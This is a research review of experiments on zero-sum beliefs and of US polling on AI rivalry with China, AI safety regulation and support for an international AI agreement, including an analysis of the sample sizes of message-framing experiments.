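### Correcting beliefs about one negotiation

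Negotiation researchers have studied a narrower belief that may be easier to change. Negotiators with a "fixed-pie" belief assume that whatever the other side wants must be bad for them. Pietroni (2008) explains that negotiators often don't know the other side's priorities, so they assume the other side wants the same things they do, and just as much.

Suppose an employer and a job applicant are negotiating the start date and the number of days worked from home. Getting their way on the start date is worth 80 points to the employer and 20 to the applicant, and for home working the values are reversed. If they split both issues down the middle, each gets 50 points, but if each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, each gets 80. Two people who assume that their priorities are the same will probably settle for 50 each and think it fair.

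*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators began by expecting their interests to be completely opposed. Many realized this was wrong, mostly in the first few minutes, and those who realized it early earned more than those who realized it late. A substantial number also missed issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. For example, an employer and a job applicant might both prefer a June start date but compromise on July. The two mistakes were unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other.

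In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), the same researchers used negotiators' spontaneous comments to track this learning. Negotiators who started with the wrong belief did not necessarily get worse results if they discovered the mistake early. But good negotiators may both notice more and bargain better, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that correcting the belief helps.

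Thompson and DeHarpport (1994), in *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation*, avoided this problem by controlling what negotiators learned. Pairs completed four bargaining tasks. After each one, some negotiators received a full account of what the opponent had wanted, some learned only how well the opponent had done, and some learned nothing. The full account led to more accurate judgments and better joint agreements in later tasks. Knowing only the opponent's result did not help, which makes sense because an employer's score of 80 does not tell the applicant which issue the employer cared about. A message that China also gained from some agreement might fail for the same reason if it did not explain why China's gain took nothing away from the United States.

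Thompson (1991) found in *Information exchange in negotiation* that joint results improved even when only one negotiator gave or sought information, and that those who gave it did not end up with less. Pressure to think carefully can also help. In *Unfixing the fixed pie*, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000) made negotiators accountable for how they negotiated, which weakened fixed-pie beliefs during face-to-face talks and improved the agreements.

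The strength of people's initial fixed-pie beliefs also varies with the type of negotiation. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) reports that these beliefs are stronger when people negotiate over interests than when they disagree about ideas. *The 'fixed' pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* (2020) reports that people arrive with weaker fixed-pie beliefs when several parties are involved than when there are only two. Talks among several countries about technical safety problems might therefore begin with weaker fixed-pie beliefs than a US-Chinese dispute over chips, though nobody in these studies was negotiating for a government.

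Corrections work well in these experiments partly because the researchers design tasks with a hidden joint gain, so a negotiator who assumes there is none is always wrong. Negotiators can also ask questions and see the benefit within minutes, while someone reading about a treaty in the news can do neither. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what might help diplomats than about what might persuade voters. Learning that one employer cares about start dates also doesn't necessarily change a person's general belief that life is zero-sum.

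### When people accept the fact and keep the policy

*Whose American Dream?* (Ferroni, Rapoport and Soria, 2026) reports preliminary results from a closer test of public messages, in this case about immigration. In January and February 2026, the researchers divided about 3,550 US-born Americans into three groups. One group saw no video, and another saw a 30-second video explaining that immigrants earn less on average than US-born Americans. The third saw a one-minute version, which added that immigrants' children who grow up in low-income families earn about $51,000 a year as adults, compared with $42,000 for children of US-born parents from similar families.

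The longer video could have shifted people's views in either direction, because viewers might see immigrants' success as a contribution to the country or as competition for jobs. Before the videos, about 45 percent of participants had said that immigrants' economic success often or almost always comes at the expense of US-born workers.

At the start, only 15 percent of participants believed that immigrants' children were the more upwardly mobile group. The longer video raised that share by 22 percentage points among everyone assigned to it, and by an estimated 42 points among those who watched and understood it. Within the latter group, the estimated increase was smaller for people with the zero-sum belief (32 points) than for people without it (47 points).

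Support for immigration and for immigrants' access to welfare rose on average, while views on redistribution stayed the same. Zero-sum viewers became more likely to agree that the government should care equally for immigrants and natives, but did not come to favor more open immigration. One of the presentation's slides describes the same message as having "opposite effects" on different people, but the results look more like a weaker effect than an opposite one, since the researchers found no backlash. They measured the zero-sum belief only before the videos, so the experiment shows how people with that belief respond to a message, not whether the message reduces the belief.

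People can also accept a correction and find a new reason for their old position. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* reports an experiment in which participants believed corrective information about how immigrants behave, then changed their standard of acceptable behavior so that their attitudes could stay the same. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise concede that both countries would gain and then object that the other country doesn't deserve to.

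### What makes a change last

Balietti and Marino-Fages measured everything in one session and describe the effect as temporary activation of a belief, so it may have faded within hours. Andrews Fearon and Götz doubt that brief exercises of this kind can meaningfully change a zero-sum mindset, which fits with how stable people's scores are over several months. Matsunaga and colleagues are more hopeful in their review because they see zero-sum thinking as partly a reaction to threat and competition. Both views may be right, since a prime can change which belief comes to mind first without changing a person's lasting beliefs.

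*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study when a whole population's outlook changes and stays changed. In the model, people meet in pairs. Some encounters are zero-sum and reward competitive effort, while the rest are positive-sum and reward cooperation. People with a zero-sum worldview recognize every zero-sum encounter but mistake some positive-sum ones for zero-sum. People with a positive-sum worldview make the reverse mistake. Everyone tends to copy those who do better, so without other influences, the worldview that causes fewer mistakes takes over.

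Two other forces can prevent this. One is conformity, because people like to agree with those around them. The other is what the researchers call a cultural authority, such as a political leader or a television channel, that converts people to its preferred worldview. If p is the share of people with a zero-sum worldview and the authority promotes the positive-sum one, then

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)[s + α(2p − 1)] − βp

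Here s is the payoff advantage of the zero-sum worldview (negative if its payoff is lower), α is the strength of conformity, and β is the strength of the authority's message.

Suppose cooperation has become the better policy for a society, but nearly everyone in it still has a zero-sum worldview, with s at −1 and α at 2. Without any message, conformity keeps that worldview in place as long as more than 75 percent of people hold it, even though the worldview makes them worse off.

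| Strength of message (β) | While the message continues | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | The zero-sum share falls to 95% and stays there | It returns to nearly 100% |
| 0.07 | The share keeps falling toward zero | It keeps falling if it is already below 75%, and otherwise recovers |

The stronger message is less than twice as strong as the weaker one, but it can change the society permanently, because past the 75 percent mark both conformity and people's own experience eventually reinforce it. If the zero-sum worldview brought better results (s at +1), the message would have to be nine times as strong to shift everyone, and the change would outlast the campaign only if the zero-sum share had dropped below 25 percent. A message's effect is therefore much more likely to last when people's daily experience confirms the message.

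If people with a positive-sum worldview mostly meet each other, they share the rewards of cooperating, and their worldview can also spread even where it is too optimistic. When zero-sum and positive-sum encounters have equal stakes and a fifth of people always meet others who share their worldview, the positive-sum worldview prevails as long as fewer than 60 percent of encounters are zero-sum. Media companies can use the same mechanism to spread zero-sum thinking by gathering like-minded people around a zero-sum message.

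These numbers are only illustrative, since Gavrilets and Seabright did not fit their model to data. The model's starting assumption is also open to question. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* finds some positive-sum settings in which people do better by following zero-sum decision rules, so there is no general reason to expect such rules to die out. Mengesha (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and the Evolutionary Origins of Zero-Sum Norms*, offers another reason they may survive, which is that people may misperceive the payoffs. If people copy what only looks successful, experience will correct them slowly or not at all.

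Sometimes the conditions that make zero-sum thinking accurate need to change. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* gives the example of the energy company Enron, which ranked employees against each other and fired those at the bottom. Under that rule, employees who helped a colleague could lose their own jobs as a result. A poster saying that teamwork benefits everyone would have been false unless Enron abolished the ranking.

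Field evidence on lasting change is sparse. A few statistics about immigrants can improve Americans' attitudes toward them for at least a month, but this is a narrower change than a shift in worldview. Gavrilets and Seabright say that appeals to common interest apparently worked at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine, though their long-run impact "remains to be demonstrated". They know of no rigorous evaluation of larger efforts such as South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. They also suspect that zero-sum messages have a natural advantage because these are simpler and appeal to fear of loss.

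Their model helps distinguish the effects of growth, forecasts and explanations. Growth that people experience makes more of their encounters positive-sum, which changes which worldview serves them best. A forecast of growth is only a message, and it competes with other messages until the growth arrives. Explaining how both sides gain from one exchange only prevents a single mistake.

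## What the public thinks about AI rivalry and AI agreements

An abundance message can raise support for an AI agreement only among people who don't already support one, so its potential effect depends on current opinion. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many also favor slower development and shared oversight. These preferences conflict only when people have to choose between them, which some polls require and others don't.

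### How much Americans care about leading

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 54% | 32% | 14% |
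| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

A year earlier, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported a seemingly much stronger result. RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of these, 72 percent chose 6 or higher and 37 percent chose 10. Different answer scales probably explain most of the gap between Pew's 43 percent and RAND's 72 percent. Someone mildly in favor of US leadership might choose 6 or 7 on RAND's scale but "somewhat important" on Pew's. In Pew's survey, 77 percent called US leadership at least somewhat important.

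Competing with China also looks less urgent alongside other goals. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on what the government should prioritize in AI, about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, compared with slightly under half for competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed about human control but differed more on competition with other countries (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

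Young Americans hold stronger zero-sum beliefs than older ones, yet in Pew's table they are less than half as likely to call US leadership in AI very important. This is the opposite of what we would expect if zero-sum beliefs drove the wish to lead. The comparison is between groups rather than individuals, so zero-sum beliefs could still matter among people of the same age. But something else must outweigh any such effect, perhaps memories of the Cold War or weaker national attachment among the young.

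RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and again 72 percent chose 6 or higher. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.56, so they shared about 31 percent of their variation. People who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about US leadership but were not more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry reflects Americans' broader views of China more than fears about AI itself. That is plausible, though the evidence depends on self-rated familiarity.

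### Who is ahead and who will gain

Someone who thinks the United States is losing the AI race has a reason to want an agreement, since stopping early would limit the damage. The trade experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests the opposite reaction: Americans who read that China would overtake their country became less willing to trade with it. We can't yet tell from polls which reaction is more common for AI, and poll results conflict even on which country Americans think is ahead.

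In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were level, and 33 percent weren't sure. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll of 1,068 adult citizens taken a month earlier, asked people to rate each country's AI research separately. For each country, 48 percent rated its research better than average or the best in the world, but 12 percent chose "the best in the world" for the United States, compared with 6 percent for China.

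The direct comparison may have reminded people of news stories about Chinese progress, or respondents may have thought that both countries were good at AI but China was better. Either way, many people probably don't have a settled view. A message that begins by telling Americans they are ahead, or behind, could therefore change their belief about who is leading as well as the conclusion they draw from it.

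Pew also found that 51 percent of respondents expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7 percent expected AI to narrow it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap (60 versus 45 percent), as were people with a bachelor's degree compared with those without one (62 versus 46 percent).

Rich and poor countries can both gain while the gap between them grows, so expecting a wider gap is not in itself a zero-sum belief. Pew's question can't distinguish people who expect both to gain from people who think rich countries will gain at the expense of poor ones. The first group would learn nothing new from an abundance message, and any objection they have would be to how the gains are divided.

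### Trust in international partnerships

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 percent of RAND's respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10. RAND then asked respondents who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems.

The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, ahead of the US government, private firms and foreign governments. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but it could also express distrust of every option, which would fit other polls from 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*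 (2026) found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

These percentages don't show whether the people who want American leadership are the same people who would trust a multinational partnership. A statistical model in the paper helps to answer this. It estimates how the odds of choosing each institution over "none of the above" change when one of a person's ratings rises by a point and their other ratings, age, income and sex stay the same. The table converts the paper's coefficients into percentage changes in those odds.

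| One point higher on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | No reliable change | +12% | −9% |
| Importance of US leadership | +18% | +28% | +26% | +19% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | No reliable change | No reliable change | +14% | +11% |

People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, but they were also more likely to choose every other institution, so the wish to lead seems to go with having an opinion about AI in general. People who worried more about China were more likely to choose American operators. Sargent and colleagues suggest that US-China tensions may need to ease before Americans accept oversight by institutions outside the United States. Their model supports this only modestly, because worried respondents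 were not reliably less likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", although the partnership would become somewhat less popular relative to the US government.

The question did not specify which countries would belong to the partnership. A respondent could have pictured a partnership with Britain and Japan, and might reject one that included China. "Manage and operate" also fits a joint AI project better than a treaty or a set of shared standards. The answers show that many Americans who want the US to lead in AI also trust an international body, but they are weak evidence about support for a deal with China.

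### When safety competes with the lead

Public support for caution is highest when the only drawback mentioned is slower AI development. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Asked to choose among four speeds of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

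Support was lower in a Politico poll from the same month, which asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of more advanced AI. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 48 percent of the 2,064 adults agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58 percent wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Donald Trump's. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 28 percent of Harris voters and 40 percent of Trump voters wanted to keep building, so a pause had slightly more support than opposition even among Trump voters.

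The same poll asked whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. This time, the public was split, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Mentioning rivals therefore seems to have somewhat reduced support for caution. But accepting a slowdown isn't quite the same as choosing a pause, so the mention of other countries can't fully explain the difference between the two results.

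A mention of China does not always divide people. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option was fairly easy to choose, though, because voters were not told that the United States would lose its lead. They could assume that careful American companies would still win.

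In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between looser AI rules and stricter ones that might let China take the lead. A majority chose stricter rules (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed to stricter rules than Democrats or independents were, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

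A year earlier, another Change Research survey found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. It also found majority support for maintaining America's lead and for slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and an American lead, and that most choose safety when they can't have both. This fits most of the polls, but the Politico result suggests that voters' choice can depend on how a question describes the sacrifice.

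Older polls show a similar pattern. TIME reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters doubted that the United States should race China without domestic rules. In another 2024 poll, by America's New Majority Project, a plurality agreed that Chinese leadership in AI threatened American safety more than rapid development at home did. The project noted that the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, but that only a minority favored rapid development.

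### How the choices on offer change the answer

All of these forced choices are about what the United States should do alone, with China's behavior treated as fixed. Respondents can choose American caution and a possible Chinese lead, or American speed and a possible disaster, but not an agreement under which both countries slow down. This makes the contest look zero-sum even to someone who doesn't think of it that way, because China catches up while the United States works on safety.

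Adding a third choice could change the results a great deal. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which conducts polls and research on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centers also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them.

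Many voters who choose a ban are evidently doing so to reject the alternative. Some people who choose speed over safety in a poll about China may be doing the same, and might prefer a mutual slowdown if they could have one. Others might reject a mutual slowdown because they don't expect China to keep its word. The existing questions can't distinguish between these two groups.

AIPI emphasizes that support for federal oversight of AI stayed between 59 and 78 percent across eight framings. In five, respondents chose between an oversight policy and a lighter one, and in the other three they supported or opposed a single policy. Support was lowest for government testing of the most capable models for national security risks, and highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

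The range is reassuring about the general direction of opinion, but it is a poor measure of the effect of wording, because security testing and mandatory standards are different policies and people could reasonably like one more than the other. One of the report's headings also overstates the agreement by saying that every oversight measure tested clears 65 percent among Republicans. The same report puts their support for government-led safety standards at 61 percent.

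Some of the organizations behind these polls have an interest in the results. AIPI paid for a survey that it presents as evidence of a "safety majority", and America's New Majority Project publishes its findings with advice on how to use them. RAND paid for its survey with its own income and philanthropic gifts, while news organizations and universities produced several of the others. Fox News and AIPI both found strong support for caution, so a sponsor's views probably don't explain that result, though they may have more influence on which questions pollsters ask.

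### What Americans would do with China

Kafura's report for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which has polled Americans about foreign policy for decades, covers relations with China more broadly.

 

*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans surveyed in July 2026 said the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 percent preferred actively limiting the growth of China's power. Among Republicans, 63 percent of those who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of the rest wanted cooperation. Sixty-four percent of moderate and conservative Democrats and 72 percent of liberal Democrats also wanted cooperation.

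Americans' opinion of China has improved quickly. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), their average rating of the country rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in 2026, and Republicans' average rose from 20 to 31. Kafura notes that the public's shift matches Trump's move toward engagement since a meeting with Xi Jinping in May 2026, but most MAGA Republicans still prefer containment. If they simply followed Trump, they would be expected to change their minds first. Since 61 percent of Republicans identify with the MAGA movement, a Republican president who wanted an AI agreement might face more resistance from the party's base than from the country as a whole.

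The public supports cooperation in general, but not every kind of cooperation on AI. The table compares four proposals from different polls, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Proposal | Partner | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies share AI research | Chinese companies | 10% | 53% |
| The US coordinates with others on AI standards | Allies | 55% | 26% |
| Friendly cooperation and engagement, with no mention of AI | China | 57% | 40% |
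| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with inspections | Other nations, not named | 74% | 26% |

The first row comes from YouGov's May 2026 poll, in which 35 percent also wanted a closer relationship with China and only 15 percent wanted a more distant one. Much of the opposition to sharing AI research therefore came from people who didn't want a more distant relationship with China. Thirty-six percent weren't sure about sharing the research and might be persuaded either way.

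The second row comes from AIPI's survey, in which 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supported coordinating with allies. More supported export controls to keep AI technology from adversaries (61 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans). Many voters apparently want to cooperate with allies while competing with rivals. A poll question about "international cooperation" alone could therefore draw high support even if there were little support for a deal with China.

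People can see China as a rival and still think economic ties with it have done more good than harm. American Compass, a think tank that has proposed its own export controls on AI chips, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in May 2026. Its report, *Disfavored Nation* (2026), found that respondents saw China as a rival or adversary, yet 59 percent judged the opening and integration of US and Chinese markets to have been mostly positive, as did 82 percent of Generation Z. Here too, the youngest adults were more positive about China than their stronger zero-sum beliefs would suggest.

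### A treaty that would include inspections

None of these polls asked about an AI agreement between the United States and China, although the two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026. The closest substitute is a question about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets without a human decision. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read a proposal for an international treaty that would ban these weapons and let a United Nations agency inspect members' weapons systems. They rated arguments for and against it before giving their own view.

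One argument against the treaty was that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage, and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back." Sixty percent of respondents found this at least somewhat convincing, including 65 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. Yet 74 percent favored the treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans, 77 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents.

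Since 60 percent found the argument about cheating convincing and only 26 percent opposed the treaty, at least 34 percent found the argument convincing and favored the treaty anyway. People can therefore sincerely worry about cheating and still support the treaty. The arguments in favor seem to have been stronger. The warning about uncontrolled weapons was very convincing to 48 percent, compared with 22 percent for the argument about cheating.

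That comparison is flawed because the argument about cheating also claimed that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. Someone could have found it convincing for either of those reasons without thinking about violations. The proposal's inspections may also have eased some people's distrust, but the survey can't show how much they mattered because it didn't test a version without inspections.

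Support for the treaty fell from 81 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The treaty would also ban only one type of weapon, which is much narrower than limiting AI development. Companies could still build the commercial systems that would produce most of the promised wealth, so supporters would give up little of it.

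All of these polls surveyed Americans, so they don't measure whether people in China or Europe would accept the same terms. An agreement needs support, or at least tolerance, in more than one country. The Chinese respondents in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment supported a trade agreement on average, even when they read that China would overtake the United States. But trade is a familiar subject, and people who accept a trade agreement may still object to foreign inspectors in their country's data centers.

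### Why people might oppose an agreement

Zero-sum belief is one possible reason to oppose cooperation with China on AI. YouGov's May 2026 poll offers a rough check, because it asked the same people about trade and about sharing AI research. In the poll, 49 percent thought that trade with China made the United States better off, and 13 percent thought it made the country worse off. Since 55 percent thought that China gained, a positive-sum view of trade seems to be common.

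Even if everyone who thought trade with China hurt the United States also opposed sharing AI research, they would account for only 13 of the 53 percentage points of opposition. At least three quarters of the people who opposed sharing must therefore have had some other reason. They may hold zero-sum beliefs about AI specifically, but the poll did not ask about that.

Dislike of China doesn't fully explain the opposition either. Only 10 percent of respondents thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, but 39 percent thought they should share medical research. The same people answered both questions, and both were about Chinese companies, so the difference must come from the kind of research. Perhaps people see a cure as something both countries can use, and AI as something China could use against them. They may also consider AI research a more valuable trade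 secret. The gap between the two answers qualifies RAND's conclusion that worry about Chinese leadership in AI is mostly worry about China.

Someone who believes that both countries would gain from a mutual slowdown could still oppose it because they distrust China and think it might continue in secret. Arguments about abundance would not address that concern, but inspections might. The weapons survey suggests that many Americans take cheating seriously but will support a treaty that includes inspections. But the survey did not name China, and people may be less forgiving of a particular rival than of unnamed countries.

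Fear of military loss is just as hard to isolate. It could explain why export controls are popular, but so could a wish to protect American companies. A treaty that gave up a whole class of weapons wasn't deeply unpopular, which suggests that this fear isn't overwhelming. Respondents may have been more frightened of the weapons than of fighting without them. The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project doesn't isolate this fear either, because people who called Chinese leadership in AI a risk to American safety could have been thinking of war, spying or economic pressure.

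No survey described here measures both zero-sum belief and support for international cooperation on AI in the same people. YouGov's poll comes closest, but trade is only one area where people may hold zero-sum beliefs, and sharing research with Chinese companies is an unusually demanding form of cooperation. A published breakdown of the poll's answers could show whether people who think trade hurts the United States are more opposed to sharing AI research than other people are, though even a strong link would not show that the belief caused the opposition.

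## Whether messages about AI change support for cooperation

No large enough experiment appears to have tested whether an abundance framing changes support for international cooperation on AI. Several large experiments tested messages about AI's benefits, but they measured support for AI itself or for rules within one country. Others measured support for cooperation, but they used warnings about an arms race or varied the terms of the agreement. The UK priming experiment was large enough, but it measured donations and views on redistribution, not views on AI.

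### Three articles about a US-China arms race

The closest large test dates from June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 US adults. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was starting, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. About a quarter then went straight to the questions, while the others read one of three short news articles before answering.

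Participants rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

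| Article | Person quoted | Support for military investment | Support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| The race could increase the risk of catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Lower | No reliable change |
| The same risk, with an appeal to use AI for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking | No reliable change | No reliable change |

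*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter in the web version of the Center for the Governance of AI's report, gives the one reliable drop as 27 percent, while the report's summary calls it slight. Like the 86 percent drop in Nguyen and colleagues' trade experiment, the 27 percent figure probably exaggerates the change, because Americans on average agreed only weakly with the statement to begin with.

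Two of the three articles warned of catastrophic war, but only one of them changed any answers, so the warning alone can't explain the effect. Readers may have trusted Musk more than Hawking on this subject. Hawking's appeal was also about what humanity should do with AI, which may have turned readers' attention away from military budgets. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had any effect, the probability that at least one comparison would look reliable could be as high as one in four.

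The wording of the statements may explain why the Musk article reduced support for military investment without increasing support for cooperation. Every participant had already read in the cooperation statement that an arms race was dangerous, so the article added little. The investment statement included only a warning that the race might get worse, and the article gave participants a reason to worry about that.

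Zhang and Dafoe favor an explanation based on trade-offs. Many participants did not treat cooperation and military investment as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among readers of the Musk article and −0.06 among people who read no article, so the Musk readers seemed slightly more aware of a conflict. But only about 430 people in each group answered both questions, and gaps of that size between two such groups often arise by chance.

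The experiment can't show what a race framing does on its own, because even the comparison group had just read that a race was starting. The nationalist article may have failed because it repeated what people had already read. The Hawking article is also a weak test of abundance framing. It appealed to shared humanity, but it mentioned no new wealth and began with the threat of war.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on particular AI problems. The average estimates ranged from 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48 percent for making sure AI systems follow human values. These answers measure what people expect, which can differ from what they want.

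### Small experiments with a crisis scenario

One of the few later experiments about the US and China also measured expectations. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. Its 42 participants came from a LessWrong channel on the messaging app Telegram. About half imagined being the US president and hearing that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, China would soon give the system control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Thirty-eight percent of this group authorized the strike.

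Everyone then estimated the probability of four events within the next 100 years.

| What the US and China might do | Average estimate without the scenario | Average estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Allow inspections of each other's AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| Robustly pause AI development together | 13% | 19% |
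| Move most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

A combined test of the four differences gave a p-value of 0.040, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the same people made all four estimates. Someone who is optimistic about inspections will usually be optimistic about a pause too, so a few optimists assigned by chance to the scenario group would raise its average on all four. If individual estimates typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 21 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is more than the largest difference in the table, 9 points.

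Two more experiments reported on LessWrong, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured support for cooperation directly. In one, participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded that no one should have it. The other used a crisis scenario like the one above. Neither exercise reliably changed attitudes to cooperation. Conservatives were more willing than liberals to authorize the strike (90 versus 20 percent), but the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly. As in the 2018 survey, people could support both force and cooperation.

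Support also had little room to rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI was above 6. That probably overstates their enthusiasm for an international agreement, since most people would object to one country solely controlling almost anything important. But agreement with a more demanding view, that a joint international project is preferable to a race, still averaged between 5.6 and 6.1.

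The bigger problem with these experiments is their sample size. The table shows how often a two-group experiment would detect a real effect at the conventional 5 percent significance threshold. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a change of 5 percentage points, and 0.2 is 10 points.

| People per group | Chance of detecting 0.1 standard deviations | Chance of detecting 0.2 standard deviations |
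|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 11% | 29% |
| 430 (about the size of Zhang and Dafoe's groups) | 31% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 81% | More than 99% |

A message that raised support for a treaty from 50 to 60 percent would be very valuable to a campaign, but an experiment with 40 people would fail to detect the increase nine times out of ten. The null results on LessWrong therefore rule out only very large effects and are no evidence that such messages don't work. Zhang and Dafoe's null results are more informative, but even their experiment would usually have missed a 5-point change.

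Small samples also make positive results unreliable. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to be roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any experiment that detects it will overestimate it, reporting at least three times its true size.

### Changing the agreement and not the message

Much larger experiments have tested what kind of agreement people prefer. In these conjoint experiments, participants choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure each feature's effect.

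*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a survey of 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, conducted between June and August 2024. Each proposed international AI agreement in the survey specified how many of the world's 195 countries would join (40, 80, 120 or 160), who would write it, how countries would enforce it, and which problem it would address.

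People most strongly preferred agreements with many members. They also liked agreements with some form of enforcement. In all six countries, they preferred the United Nations as the author over the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together. The preference for the UN fits the suspicion that Ali and colleagues model, in which a rival's enthusiasm for a deal is a reason to doubt it, because neither the United States nor China would write the first draft. But people may simply think the UN is the proper author of a global agreement, and the experiment did not collect their reasons.

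Voters who prefer an agreement with many members may accept that it has to include rivals such as China, since an agreement among 160 countries leaves out only 35. This is an inference, because the proposals gave the number of countries but did not name them.

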